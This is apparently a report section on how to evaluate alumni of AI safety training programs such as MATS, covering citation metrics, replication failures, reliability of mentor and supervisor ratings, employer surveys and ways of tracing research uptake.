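These figures may not apply exactly to alumni. Academics submitted what they considered their best work, and 84% of the graded articles received three or four stars. With so few weak papers, the correlation is probably lower than it would be across the full range of quality, so citations might distinguish Ana's paper from Ben's better than they distinguish two good papers. Other features of the exercise could have raised the correlation. Eleven of the panels could look at citation data when their two reviewers disagreed, and each reviewer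 had about 370 pieces of work to grade in a year, which left little time to check an experiment.

The test also covers only journal articles, whereas most machine learning papers appear at conferences. *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (2025) found a weak link between reviewers' scores and later citations at most conferences, and almost none at NeurIPS, one of the largest.

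### Citations to findings that fail to replicate

New researchers most need to show that their work is sound, and citations can be a very poor measure of soundness. *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) used three large projects that had rerun published experiments from psychology, economics and the general science journals *Nature* and *Science*. It covered the 80 papers for which experts had bet on the outcome before the rerun. A finding counted as replicated if the new experiment gave a statistically significant effect in the same direction.

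Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found that by the end of 2019, papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than papers that replicated. The gap was about 16 citations a year, and it persisted after the failures became public. Only 12% of later citations of the failed findings acknowledged the failure, so criticism can't explain the extra citations.

Papers that experts bet would fail to replicate also had more citations, so at least some specialists could see weaknesses that other authors overlooked or ignored. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers may apply lower standards to more interesting results, but they couldn't test this directly because they had no data on rejected papers.

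The result is weaker than the title suggests. Eighty papers is a small sample because citation counts are so skewed, and the estimated citation gap was largest for *Nature* and *Science*. In the psychology project, the gap was small and not statistically significant. Each project usually reran only one result per paper, which may not have been the main one. The study is good evidence that citations don't reliably identify sound work in these fields, but poor evidence that unsound work is generally cited more.

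Unsound findings are common enough for this to matter. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) retested claims from 164 papers in 54 journals, and about half of the papers (49.3%) replicated. This report has no comparable figure for AI safety, where experiments on software are often cheaper to repeat than experiments on people. But the same incentive plausibly applies, since Ana's 95% is more exciting than the true figure and authors who cite her abstract are unlikely to check it.

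### What a few early papers show about a person

Over time, able researchers probably do write papers that are cited more, so an employer who accepts all this might still look at a candidate's citations. But it takes many papers to see the difference.

In *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016) reconstructed the careers of thousands of scientists in seven disciplines and recorded how many citations each paper had ten years after publication. A scientist's most cited paper was equally likely to be the first they published, the last or any in between. To test this, they shuffled the citation counts among each scientist's own papers but kept the publication dates fixed. The shuffled careers looked just like the real ones. Scientists tend to publish their most cited paper in the first 20 years of their careers, but only because they write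 more papers then.

Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for his first published paper, and John Fenn won one for work he published late in life, after Yale had forced him to retire. If an alumna writes 40 papers, the chance that her most cited one is among the first three is 3 in 40, or 7.5%.

Luck alone did not fit the data, however, because some scientists' papers did consistently better than others'. Sinatra and colleagues therefore modeled the citations of a paper as a product:

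citations after ten years = Q × p

Here Q is a fixed number for each scientist and p is the luck of the individual paper, drawn from the same distribution for everyone. On a logarithmic scale, they estimated a variance of 0.21 for Q and 0.93 for p. Differences between scientists thus account for 0.21/(0.21 + 0.93), or 18%, of the variation in a single paper's citations. Averaging over more papers cancels some of the luck. For n papers, the reliability of the average as a measure of Q is:

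reliability = 0.21 / (0.21 + 0.93/n)

This gives 0.31 for two papers, 0.40 for three and 0.69 for ten. Reaching 0.8 would take 18 papers. The median MATS alumnus has zero to three papers, depending on the cohort, and none of those papers has had ten years to collect citations. Three well-cited early papers make a high Q more likely, but if an employer ranked candidates by citations of their early papers, the differences in rank would mostly reflect luck.

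Later work supports the model's claim about luck more firmly than its claim about ability. *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) found that the biggest hit also falls at random in other creative careers, and noted that one hit is not enough for a high Q. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) modified the model so that a person's level can rise for a period, which would make early papers a worse guide to later ones. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) disputes the need for Q. In its model, authors pick a few papers at random, cite them and copy some of their references, so papers that already have citations attract more. An upgraded version of this model could also produce the differences between scientists that Sinatra and colleagues attributed to talent.

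Even if Q is real, it describes a person's tendency to attract citations. An alumnus who stays in a famous mentor's group for ten years could have a high Q partly because of the group.

### The case for citations in large groups

Researchers who defend citation measures mostly agree that citations are a poor way to judge one paper or one person. They defend the measures for groups, because some papers get too many citations for their quality and others too few, and these errors may cancel out in an average over hundreds of papers.

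Traag and Waltman tested this on the same 2014 exercise as The Metric Tide. They argued that The Metric Tide should have compared institutions rather than individual papers, because the REF exists to assess institutions. They compared each university department's share of four-star papers with its share of papers in the top 10% by citations. The correlation was 0.86 in physics and above 0.8 in clinical medicine, chemistry, economics and public health. In physics, where about 30% of papers got four stars, replacing the panel's grades with citations would typically have changed a department's share by about 3 percentage points. Their model of how much two panels would disagree suggests that using a different panel would have changed the share almost as much.

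They also point out, fairly, that when citations and panels disagree, the panel may be wrong. Traag (2025) later wrote that research quality is unobservable, so neither measure can be treated as the truth when testing the other.

But the method failed for some departments, even in physics. Citations would have given Aberystwyth University 255% more four-star papers than the panel did, and Oxford 22% fewer. In mathematics, the correlation between the two shares was only 0.39.

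Traag and Waltman also show how easily size can produce false agreement. They generated two unrelated sets of random numbers and multiplied each pair by the size of an imaginary institution. The products correlated at 0.7 to 0.8. In mathematics, the correlation rose from 0.39 for shares to 0.96 for totals. Likewise, if an evaluator found that training programs with more citations also had more papers that experts rated highly, the reason might simply be that those programs had more papers.

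Thelwall and colleagues likewise accept using citations to assess groups, but the group has to be larger where the link between citations and quality is weaker. A small department may be enough if the correlation is above 0.5, but a very large one may be needed if it is lower. They add that averaging doesn't remove a bias that affects all the papers in a group.

Averaging scores over many papers reduces the effect of luck but not of advantages the papers share, which is a serious problem for training programs. Suppose luck changes a typical paper's score by 1 point in either direction, while a famous mentor adds 0.3 points to every paper in the group. Averaging 100 papers reduces the effect of luck to about 0.1 points, but the mentor's 0.3 points remain. A fashionable topic would have the same effect. A university physics department spreads its papers over many senior researchers and topics,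 whereas a small fellowship may have six mentors who all work on language models.

Most programs also produce too few papers for luck to average out. If 4 of a program's 20 two-year-old papers are in the top 10% for their field, its share is 20%, twice the average. But its underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 44%, so the program could easily be average. With 40 out of 200 papers, the range would be about 15% to 26%. MATS has more than 220 papers in all and might reach 200 once enough of them are two years old, but a fellowship that produces ten papers a year would need 20 years to produce that many.

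## Collecting ratings from mentors and employers

Most alumni have published too little, and too recently, for citations to be a good measure of their research. Mentors can judge a fellow's work while it is still under way, including work that never becomes a paper. They also know things that a paper's readers don't, such as which co-author found the bug that changed the result. However, different mentors may give the same fellow different scores.

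### What MATS asks mentors

Halfway through its winter 2023–24 program, MATS asked mentors to score their fellows out of 10 on four dimensions. The averages were 7.4 for depth (technical skill in the fellow's own area), 6.9 for breadth (understanding of what the major alignment organizations work on), 7.2 for taste (choosing and revising a research direction) and 7.0 for theory of change (understanding AI risks and planning research that would reduce them).

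Fellows rated themselves on the same dimensions, using a form that described some of the scores. For depth, 5 meant "Average for a researcher in this domain" and 10 meant "World class". If mentors used the scale the same way, they rated the typical fellow well above the average researcher about five weeks into a ten-week program. Many mentors were probably being generous, since almost half the cohort were students and mentors tended to rate fellows higher than fellows rated themselves. MATS had accepted only 15% of applicants, though, so some fellows surely were that good.

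MATS also asked mentors how strongly they believed that their fellow should receive support to continue AI safety research. The average rating was 8.1, on a scale where 10 meant a very strong belief, 5 meant a moderate preference for the fellow to continue, and 1 meant only that the mentor would be fine with the fellow stopping. The scale had no rating for mentors who thought that a fellow should stop.

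Another question was what the fellow could achieve in the next year. Mentors evaluated 56 of the 63 fellows. They thought 43 of those 56 (77%) could publish a first-author paper at a top conference, 23 (41%) could get a job offer from a safety team at an AI lab, and 9 (16%) could found a new AI safety research organization.

Mentors judged what a fellow could achieve "if they wanted to", so no outcome can prove a mentor wrong. Still, the later record suggests that their answers were optimistic. By May 2026, more than two years after the program, MATS's tracker had at least one paper of any kind for 65% of the people listed under cohort 5 and its extension. Mentors had thought a larger share could produce a first-author paper at a top conference within one year. The fellows they rated don't exactly match the people in the tracker, and some fellows may have preferred to do something other than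 publish.

For cohorts 6.0 to 9.0, MATS has mentor scores on four slightly different dimensions: domain skill, research execution, AI safety knowledge and mission alignment. It averages them into one score per fellow.

| Cohort | Mean | Share at 8 or above | Median | Middle half of scores | Fellows rated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 7.20 | 22% | 7.25 | 6.38–8.12 | 95 |
| 7.0 | 7.34 | 33% | 7.38 | 6.50–8.00 | 76 |
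| 8.0 | 7.16 | 25% | 7.25 | 6.56–7.75 | 106 |
| 9.0 | 7.52 | 40% | 7.50 | 6.75–8.25 | 93 |

*Average mentor score per fellow, out of 10.*

Two of the table's figures for cohort 6.0 can't both be right. If the top quarter starts at 8.12, at least 25% of fellows scored 8 or above, but the table lists 22%.

Half the fellows in cohort 8.0 have ratings within 1.2 points of each other, so small differences in how mentors use the scale can change a fellow's ranking a lot. The share of fellows rated 8 or above also exaggerates differences between cohorts, because many ratings are just below 8. The mean rating rose by only 0.36 points from cohort 8.0 to cohort 9.0, but the share rated 8 or above rose from 25% to 40%.

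MATS concluded from these figures that its changes to selection had brought no clear jump in quality. But the figures would also look like this if fellows had improved and mentors had raised their expectations at the same pace. A mentor who has supervised three strong fellows will probably compare the fourth with them.

### How high the scores run

MATS reported that mentors in its summer 2023 program rated their enthusiasm for the research continuing at 7 or higher for 94% of fellows. The average rating was 8.1, as it was the following winter. A reader, Vaniver, objected in the MATS comment thread that people usually treat 7 and 8 as neutral scores. On that reading, the result was closer to "6% of scholars failed" than to 94% succeeding.

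MATS replied that its form had described the scale to mentors. A 10 meant the mentor would be very disappointed if the research didn't continue, 5 meant "On the fence", and 1 meant stopping would be fine. MATS added that 18% of the projects had received a 10 and 28% a 9. The objector's side answered that people tend to inflate scores even when a form presents 5 as the middle, but accepted that 46% at 9 or 10 was a good result.

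A MATS mentor said they gave 7s and 8s to people they were excited about, and felt bad about giving a 9 or 10 unless it was obviously justified. An 8 from this mentor was high praise, but an 8 from a mentor who gives 10s freely could be a polite way of expressing doubt. Labeling the ends and middle of a scale with feelings such as disappointment doesn't fix this, because mentors differ in how easily they feel disappointed.

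MATS warned in the report that mentors differ in what they expect and value, which makes their judgments inconsistent, and that some mentors had not responded. Some mentors told their fellows to focus less on producing results and more on changing direction often, to develop better taste. Such a mentor might give a 9 to a fellow with nothing to publish, while another might give the same fellow a 5.

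### One overall impression behind four scores

Four scores for each fellow should show the fellow's strengths and weaknesses. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* used principal component analysis to test whether they do. This method finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most between fellows, then the weighted sum that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on.

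Each of these sums, or components, would account for about 25% of the variation if the four scores were unrelated, and the first would account for all of it if each mentor always gave four identical scores. In the MATS data, the first component accounted for 62% in cohort 6.0, 60% in 7.0, 66% in 8.0 and 69% in 9.0. It weights the four scores nearly equally, so it is close to a plain average.

With equal weights, the first component's share depends only on r, the average correlation between pairs of scores:

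share = (1 + 3r) / 4

A share of 60% therefore corresponds to an average correlation of 0.47, and 69% to 0.59. Fellows who score high on research execution usually score high on mission alignment too, but there are many exceptions.

MATS calls this a halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression of a person affects every separate score. Ana's mentor, delighted with a monitor that catches 95% of sabotage, might give her a 9 for AI safety knowledge even if they have never discussed the field.

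A halo effect is only one possible cause. The skills may go together, since a fellow who knows the field well is better able to choose an experiment that matters. Generous mentors would also produce this pattern by raising all four scores at once. MATS's analysis can't separate these causes.

Asking different people for different scores could show how much of the correlation between scores comes from the fellows and how much from the raters. Suppose that scores for research execution and AI safety knowledge correlate at 0.5 when the same mentor gives both, but at 0.2 when two mentors give one each. The 0.2 would then reflect the fellows, and the other 0.3 would come from the raters. MATS already has scores from more than one person for some fellows, but it averages them before the analysis. Comparing them instead would require no new ratings, and would also give a first estimate of how reliable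 the scores are.

MATS suggests that the average reliably captures the signal, and treats the third and fourth components as essentially noise. It may be right about those two, but other components can carry signal even when the first is large. In *Beyond Unidimensionality*, Sharma and Basnet (2026) analyzed expert ratings of 9,669 professional soccer players on 28 attributes. The first component accounted for 40.6% of the variation, but three more were clearly larger than random data would produce. One real distinction was between attacking and defending players, which a single score would hide.

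The MATS scores may show something similar. If they came from one overall impression plus equal amounts of random error, the three components after the first would each account for roughly 10% to 13% of the variation. Instead, the second accounts for 21% to 23% in every cohort, and the other two for 4% to 11%. Mentors may be distinguishing technical ability from knowledge of and commitment to AI safety. MATS reasonably advises against reading much into the second component with only about 100 fellows per cohort, but the pattern is a reason to keep the scores separate.

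A stronger reason not to rely on the average is that half of it comes from AI safety knowledge and mission alignment, neither of which is research quality. Suppose Ben, who is new to the field, gets 8 for domain skill, 9 for research execution, 5 for AI safety knowledge and 6 for mission alignment, while Ana gets 7, 7, 9 and 9. Ana averages 8 and Ben averages 7, even though both mentors agree that Ben is the better researcher. An evaluator interested in research quality should start with research execution and treat the other scores as background.

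Data on referees weakly support this worry. In MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?*, the 32 fellows in cohort 9.0 with a referee from an AI safety organization had an average mentor score of 7.65, compared with 7.31 for the others. The 40 with a referee from academic AI research averaged 7.18, compared with 7.67 for the rest. Mentors may be rewarding familiarity with their own field, or the fellows with AI safety referees may have done better work. The samples are too small to be sure the differences are real.

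### Why a coding test predicted admission but not ratings

MATS gave applicants to cohorts 7.0, 8.0 and 9.0 the same coding test, run by the company CodeSignal. According to MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*, an applicant who got in outscored one who didn't in 70% to 78% of pairs. Among those who got in, however, the rank correlation between test score and average mentor score was −0.11 in cohort 7.0, −0.18 in 8.0 and 0.02 in 9.0.

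Mentors rate only people who passed selection, a limitation statisticians call range restriction. This shrinks the correlation between coding test scores and mentor ratings in two ways. First, admitted people have more similar test scores than applicants do, so differences in scores can explain less of the variation in ratings. Second, applicants with weak test scores usually get in because of some other strength, which then raises their mentors' opinion of them. A weak correlation therefore doesn't show that coding ability is unimportant for research, or that mentors can't recognize it.

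A small example shows how strong the combined effect can be. Suppose that 25 applicants have scores from 1 to 5 for coding and for research judgment, with one applicant for each combination. A mentor's rating would equal the coding score plus twice the judgment score. Among all 25, coding correlates with the rating at 0.45. The program admits the six applicants whose two scores add up to at least 8:

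| Coding | Judgment | Mentor's rating |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 13 |
| 4 | 4 | 12 |
| 5 | 3 | 11 |
| 4 | 5 | 14 |
| 5 | 4 | 13 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 |

Among these six, the correlation between coding and the rating is exactly zero, even though coding counts toward every rating. If the program stopped considering coding, it would admit people with worse ratings.

MATS also had both scores for only 57 to 71 fellows per cohort, so each correlation could easily be off by 0.25 in either direction. Pooling the three cohorts gives a correlation of about −0.09, with a plausible range from −0.23 to 0.05. MATS took the result as significant evidence against using the test to score applicants. That conclusion is reasonable for choosing among applicants who are already strong in other ways, but the data don't show what would happen if MATS screened the whole pool without the test.

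In *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?*, MATS compared its own scores for 87 applicants with their results on a five-hour research engineering test used by Anthropic and OpenAI. The correlation was 0.05, with a range from −0.17 to 0.26. MATS warned of "severe range restriction" because all 87 had already passed several rounds of selection.

Combining more information from applications helped only a little. In MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, test scores, education and reviewers' assessments together explained 8% of the variation in mentor scores in cohort 7.0, 34% in 8.0 and 26% in 9.0. These figures are probably too high, because with seven to nine features and only 55 fellows, as in cohort 9.0, random numbers would explain about 13% to 17% of the variation. MATS suggests that much of a fellow's performance depends on things that happen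 after the application, such as the project and how well the fellow and mentor get along. Differences between mentors' standards would also lower the figures, because applications can't predict how generously a mentor will score.

An evaluator who uses mentor ratings to test another signal faces the same difficulty. A weak correlation among fellows doesn't rule out a much stronger one among all applicants, and programs rarely have ratings for those they rejected.

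### Separating a generous mentor from a good fellow

MATS places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort, so most mentors rate only one or two people, which makes it hard to tell how strict each mentor is. If a mentor's only fellow gets a 9, the fellow may be excellent or the mentor may be generous. It is easier to tell how strict a university lecturer is if they mark 200 essays, because their marks can be compared with other lecturers' marks for similar students.

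Subtracting each mentor's average score does not work here as a correction for leniency. If a mentor has only one fellow, that fellow always ends up with zero. If a mentor has two, the correction preserves the gap between their scores but removes any sign of whether both were good or both were poor. It also assumes that mentors have equally good fellows on average, but mentors' acceptance rates in winter 2023–24 ranged from 2.6% to 33%, so some could be far more selective than others. *E pluribus unum*, a commentary on workplace ratings, cautions that removing leniency statistically can have side effects.

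A second rater helps much more. Suppose Ana's mentor gives her an 8 and Ben's mentor gives him a 6, so Ana appears to be two points better. The program then asks each mentor to spend a few hours reviewing the other fellow's project and then score it.

| | Ana's mentor | Ben's mentor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 | 5 | 6.5 |
| Ben | 9 | 6 | 7.5 |

Both mentors rate Ben one point higher than Ana. Ana's mentor rates both fellows three points higher than Ben's mentor does, so the original two-point gap came entirely from the difference between the mentors.

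Real scores are noisier, because the same mentor might give a fellow a 6 one week and a 7 the next. If each score has a random error of about one point, the difference between two mentors' scores for one fellow has an error of about 1.4 points. Averaging the difference over five fellows reduces this to about 0.6. Few mentors have time to study five other projects, so it makes more sense to find people who already see many fellows.

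Research managers could also rate fellows. In winter 2023–24, MATS assigned research managers across fellows and mentors, and 92% of the fellows who answered its final survey had met with one at least once. If one manager scores a dozen fellows under six mentors, those scores can help compare the mentors' ratings. But 40% of the mentors who worked with a research manager suggested that the manager could have more research experience. Managers' scores may therefore be better evidence of how a fellow works than of whether an experiment is sound.

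A quicker way to make mentors' scores comparable is to have every mentor score the same two short project descriptions before scoring their own fellows. If most mentors give a sample project a 6 and Ana's mentor gives it a 9, the program has reason to discount the score that mentor gives Ana. This correction would be rough, since people may be stricter with a stranger's project than with their fellow's, but it would take each mentor perhaps 20 minutes. The samples could also be used to train mentors. *On putting the horse (raters and criteria) before the cart* (2024) recommends training raters on well-developed standards before collecting any ratings, instead of only calculating afterward how much they disagreed.

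Differences in leniency between mentors matter less for a cohort's average, because they mostly cancel out across 100 mentors. As with citations, though, averaging doesn't remove a bias that all the scores share, so the average of 7.52 in cohort 9.0 doesn't show that its fellows were good by any outside standard.

### Mentors who grade their own co-authors

A mentor often suggests the research question, approves the method and co-authors the paper. Giving the work a low rating therefore means admitting that the project was a poor idea or that the supervision was weak. The mentor also chose the fellow, usually over many other applicants, so a low rating can reflect badly on that choice too.

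Ratings can also affect decisions about fellows. MATS used mentors' endorsements, along with grades for fellows' research plans, to help decide who got a place in the extension. A mentor who needs another four months to finish a paper has a reason to endorse the fellow writing it. MATS (2026) found that the research plan grades agreed only weakly with mentor ratings in later cohorts. MATS also considered whether a fellow had secured independent funding, partly because this provided an outside judgment of the research.

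Fellows know that their mentors are evaluating them, which MATS noted can discourage them from revealing problems. If Ana suspects in week eight that her test examples are the wrong ones, she may hesitate to tell her mentor, who is best able to help her but whose endorsement she needs.

Even an honest mentor may not have looked closely at a fellow's work. The median fellow in winter 2023–24 reported that their mentor spent two hours a week communicating with them, or about 20 hours over the program. That is far more time than a conference reviewer spends on a paper, but about half the fellows in the summer 2023 program reported that their mentor discussed only the high-level details of the project. A mentor could work that way for ten weeks and never learn which examples Ana had used to tune her monitor.

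How good a fellow looks also depends on how much their mentor helps them. Beth Barnes ran an AI evaluations project and had managed several work trials. In an addendum to *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy*, she says she felt that how well people did depended heavily on incidental things, such as where they worked and how much effort she put into managing them. A busy mentor may therefore give a low score to a fellow who would have done well with more attention.

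Mentors are still useful raters because they are usually the only people who can describe what a fellow did, and they can give credit for a sensible idea that failed. A program should ask them for facts about the work wherever possible, and should wait until it has decided on extensions before collecting their opinions for evaluation. Someone who is not an author should judge whether the result is sound.

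### How far supervisors agree with each other

Employers avoid some of these problems because they see what an alumnus does without the program's support and have no need to defend the original project. Research on ordinary workplaces gives an idea of how reliable their ratings might be.

Researchers usually test the reliability of ratings by correlating two supervisors' ratings of the same employees. Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt combined many such studies in *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings* (1996) and found a reliability of 0.52 for supervisors' ratings of overall performance. Ratings by colleagues were less reliable. Supervisors agreed with their own ratings more than with each other's, so asking the same supervisor twice makes a rating look more reliable than it is.

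Speer, Delacruz and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-analytical estimates of interrater reliability for direct supervisor performance ratings*, argue that 0.52 is too low. Many older studies compared a direct supervisor's ratings with those of a more senior manager who saw less of the employee's work. In 22 samples where both raters supervised the employee directly, the average reliability was 0.65. It was 0.67 for ratings that supervisors gave for research and 0.60 for ratings they gave for the organization's normal use. This difference supports collecting ratings separately from decisions about pay, jobs or extensions, although the studies may have differed in other ways.

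*An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) also found 0.65 across 132 samples, but 0.57 for managers and 0.68 for other employees. It advises against using one average for every job. None of these figures is specific to AI safety research. Because that work is complex and a good result may take years to recognize, the lower end of the range seems a safer guess.

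If one supervisor's ratings have a reliability of 0.52, they can't correlate with true performance at more than about 0.72. With a reliability of 0.65, the limit is 0.81. Averaging two supervisors' ratings would raise a reliability of 0.65 to 0.79. These figures are upper limits, because supervisors can agree for reasons other than research quality. Both might like an alumnus who writes clear updates and never misses a meeting, without having checked the experiments.

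The studies also compare supervisors who rate the same employees, while a program would be comparing ratings from employers whose expectations may be quite different, such as a large AI company and a six-person nonprofit. MATS has reported that mentors sometimes hired their fellows immediately after the program, in which case the mentor's rating and the employer's rating come from the same person.

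### Australia's survey of employers

Australia has surveyed graduates' supervisors every year since 2016, so its *Employer Satisfaction Survey* is a useful model for a training program. The survey is part of QILT, a government-funded set of surveys on higher education. QILT first surveys graduates and asks those with jobs for their supervisor's contact details. It then asks the supervisor about the graduate's skills and whether they are satisfied with the graduate overall. The supervisor's survey takes about seven minutes, according to the Social Research Centre, which conducts it.

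QILT pools three years of answers when it compares universities, and it doesn't publish a result based on fewer than 25 responses. Both practices would be good for a training program to copy.

Getting responses is the hard part. In 2023, QILT sent 6,647 invitations and received 2,992 completed surveys, a response rate of 45.0% (*2023 Employer Satisfaction Survey National Report*). That rate excludes supervisors whose contact details QILT never had. QILT's *2022 ESS National Report* describes an "ongoing reluctance of graduates" to pass on their supervisor's details, which is presumably strongest among graduates whose supervisors think poorly of them.

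A training program would get very few responses. Suppose a program has 100 alumni, 75 of them work in the field, and half of those agree to share their supervisor's contact details. If 45% of the supervisors reply, the program gets about 17 responses, fewer than QILT's minimum. Pooling three cohorts would give it about 50. Asking fellows for permission when they enroll, before they know how their next job will go, might reduce the bias.

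The answers have also barely changed in ten years. In 2025, 84.2% of 2,399 supervisors were satisfied overall, and since 2016 the figure has stayed between 83.6% and 85.5%. Graduates may have been equally good throughout. But Angela Baker, an analyst at the Social Research Centre, speculated in Times Higher Education's *Employer satisfaction with graduates still high in age of AI* (2026) that employers want to believe they hired the best candidates, and may avoid low marks that would suggest they chose badly.

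Supervisors were also more positive than the graduates: 94.9% thought the degree had prepared the graduate well for the job, compared with 86.4% of graduates. MATS found the same tendency in its mentors. An AI safety employer who has picked an alumnus from hundreds of applicants would be at least as tempted to give a positive rating. "Are you satisfied?" is therefore a poor question, because nearly everyone would answer yes, just as nearly everyone in MATS's alumni survey had a job in the field.

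### How first impressions hold up

Ratings of junior researchers also go out of date. An anonymous senior AI safety researcher tested this informally for *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* by listing people they had met before 2021 and scoring out of 10 how promising each had seemed then and how promising they seemed now, often after looking up what the person had done since. The main group was 60 people who were junior and already motivated by AI safety when they met the researcher.

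The average score changed by only 0.05 points, so first impressions were not systematically too high or too low. They were much less accurate for individuals. The changes had a standard deviation of 1.37 points, and most scores were between 5 and 8. If the scores at each date had a standard deviation of 1.2, which is plausible for that range, the correlation between first and later scores would be only about 0.35.

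The researcher had first judged the two people who now seemed most promising to be "somewhat above average" and "below average". High first scores mostly stayed level or fell slightly, while low ones tended to rise. This happens whenever scores depend heavily on chance, because an extreme score is usually partly luck.

The researcher recalled the first scores years later instead of writing them down at the time. Knowing how someone's career turned out tends to change how people remember meeting them, which would probably make the first impressions look more accurate than they were. Some of the changes in score must also reflect real improvement, since junior researchers learn. Mentors should rate more accurately than this, because they see a fellow for ten weeks rather than one meeting. Still, one person's ratings of 60 acquaintances are a warning against using early scores to pick out future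 stars. A program could run a better test by storing its mentors' scores with their dates and asking the same mentors again after two years.

### A questionnaire for mentors and employers

The following questions ask for facts before opinions. Each score is defined by what happened in the work, because mentors disagree less about whether they found an error than about what an 8 means. Every scored question should offer "can't judge" and a line for evidence, so that raters are less likely to fill gaps in their knowledge with a good overall impression. The forecast has a date and a definite outcome, so the program can check later how much to discount such forecasts.

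The program should first have each rater score two sample projects on questions 4 to 6. Someone who is not an author should then answer the same three questions about each fellow's project. An employer can complete the form for one piece of work done on the job.

1. Which piece of work are you judging? Are you an author of it, and have you hired this person or do you hope to?
2. About how many hours have you spent on this work? Did you look at the data or run the code yourself?
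3. Who chose the question, designed the experiments or argument, carried out the work and wrote it up?
4. How sound is the main result? (1 = it contains an error that changes the conclusion; 3 = it survived the usual checks, but mostly because other people suggested them; 5 = this person looked for ways it could be wrong and reported what they found)
5. How original is it? (1 = it repeats a known result; 3 = it applies a known method to a new question; 5 = it introduces a question or method that specialists had missed)
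6. How useful is it to other researchers or decision-makers? (1 = I can't name anyone who should act on it; 3 = people working on this exact topic should use it; 5 = I have changed my own plans because of it)
7. How many junior researchers have you supervised in the past three years? How many of them did better research than this person?
8. What is the probability, from 0% to 100%, that this person will have a first-author paper accepted at one of the conferences listed below within 18 months?
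9. If someone repeated this work and got a different result, what would be the most likely reason?

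## Tracing whether other people used the work

A rating from a mentor or employer is one person's opinion of the work. Uptake, meaning other people using the research in their own work, products or decisions, shows whether anyone else found it worth their time. It is mainly evidence of usefulness, and it ranges from a passing mention to a changed decision.

| Kind of uptake | Where to look | What would count as proof |
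|---|---|---|
| Mentioned | Reference lists, forum posts | A sentence that names the work |
| Built on | Methods sections of later papers | An experiment or argument that starts from the work's result |
| Used as a tool or test | Code repositories, methods sections | Another group's code that runs it, or results obtained with it |
| Adopted by a lab or government | Developers' system cards, policy documents | The organization's own statement that it uses the work regularly |
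| Changed a decision | The people who decided, dated records | An account of what they would have done without it |

*Evidence of uptake, from weakest to strongest.*

Ben's discovery of a flaw in a safety test could go through all of these stages. First, a survey paper lists it. Then a second group looks for the same flaw in a related test, and a third runs Ben's code on its own models. Next, a company replaces the flawed test and says so in a system card, the document that a developer publishes with a new model to describe its tests and risks. Finally, the company delays a release because a model that passed the old test failed the new one.

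The higher steps are harder to verify. The company might have found the flaw itself, and Ben may not know whether it did. The user is usually the best source. An evaluator can ask them what they used the work for, what they would have used instead and whether they still use it. Some companies won't answer, and some uses never become public. Use by the fellow's own mentor or co-authors belongs in a separate column.

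Even widespread use doesn't prove that research is sound. Several companies could adopt Ana's monitor because of her 95% result, and each would miss about half of the sabotage.

### Telling real use from a passing citation

The easiest first step is to read the sentence in which a later paper cites the work. For *Identifying Meaningful Citations*, Valenzuela, Ha and Etzioni (2015) had an expert label 465 citations between computational linguistics papers as incidental if they only described related work or made a comparison, and important if the later paper used or extended the earlier one. Only 14.6% were important. *What Do Citation Counts Measure?* (2019), a review of citation studies, gives 10.3% from another sample.

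Two experts who labeled some of the same citations agreed on 93.9% of them, so a person who knows the field can label citations reliably. At two minutes each, 100 citations would take a little over three hours.

Valenzuela and colleagues also trained a classifier to sort the citations. When they set it to find 90% of the important citations, about 65% of those it flagged were important. For a paper with 100 citations, 15 of them important, it would flag about 20, of which 13 would be important, and miss one or two important ones. Semantic Scholar, a free search engine for research papers, bases its "Highly Influential Citations" on this work, according to *An Analysis of the Impact of Gold Open Access Publications* (2024). *Incidental or influential?* (2017) tested another classifier on the same 465 citations and found that it did well at first but made many more errors when it had to find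 the last few important ones.

The original classifier also treats a shared author as a sign of importance, because researchers often extend their own work. That makes sense for a search engine, but if Semantic Scholar still does this, its count will favor a fellow whose mentor's group keeps citing its own papers.

Language models can also sort citations. Bezerra and Amancio (2026), in *Does an LLM Need the Citation Sentence?*, tested eight of them on two standard datasets, one with six categories and one with three. They scored the results with F1, a number from 0 to 1 that combines the share of important cases found with the share of labels that are right. The best prompts reached 0.62 and 0.76, while older, smaller models trained specifically for the task reached 0.70 and 0.85. All eight models were less accurate without the citing sentence. The eight models were small by late 2026 standards,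 so a leading model would probably do better. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (2025), which covers half a million papers, used a language model to read the full text of each citing paper and label each citation as background, use or extension.

These classifiers can't tell us whether the use went well. *Can LLMs Predict Citation Intent?* (Koloveas, Chatzopoulos and colleagues, 2025) points out that citations criticizing a paper generally shouldn't count toward its impact, yet neither standard dataset has a category for criticism. A paper that runs a method to show that it fails would probably be labeled as using it. A sensible compromise is to have a model sort the citations and a person read the ones it marks as use.

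### The UK's impact case studies

The largest attempt to document how research is used is part of the REF, the British exercise that grades university research. Universities submit impact case studies, which describe how their research led to what the University of Warwick calls "beneficial and demonstrable changes outside of academia". Technopolis, the consultancy that estimated the cost of the 2021 exercise, reports that 157 universities submitted 6,781 case studies that year.

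In the next exercise, in 2029, engagement and impact will make up 25% of the score. Ulster University says panels will judge each case by its reach and significance. The impact must occur between August 2020 and July 2028, but the research can date from as early as 2008, so people may have had 20 years to use a paper. REF 2029 (2026) suggests about 1,500 words for describing the impact. It also accepts confidential cases if the organization concerned agrees, and only its staff and the assessors see them. A training program could copy that rule for work used inside AI companies.

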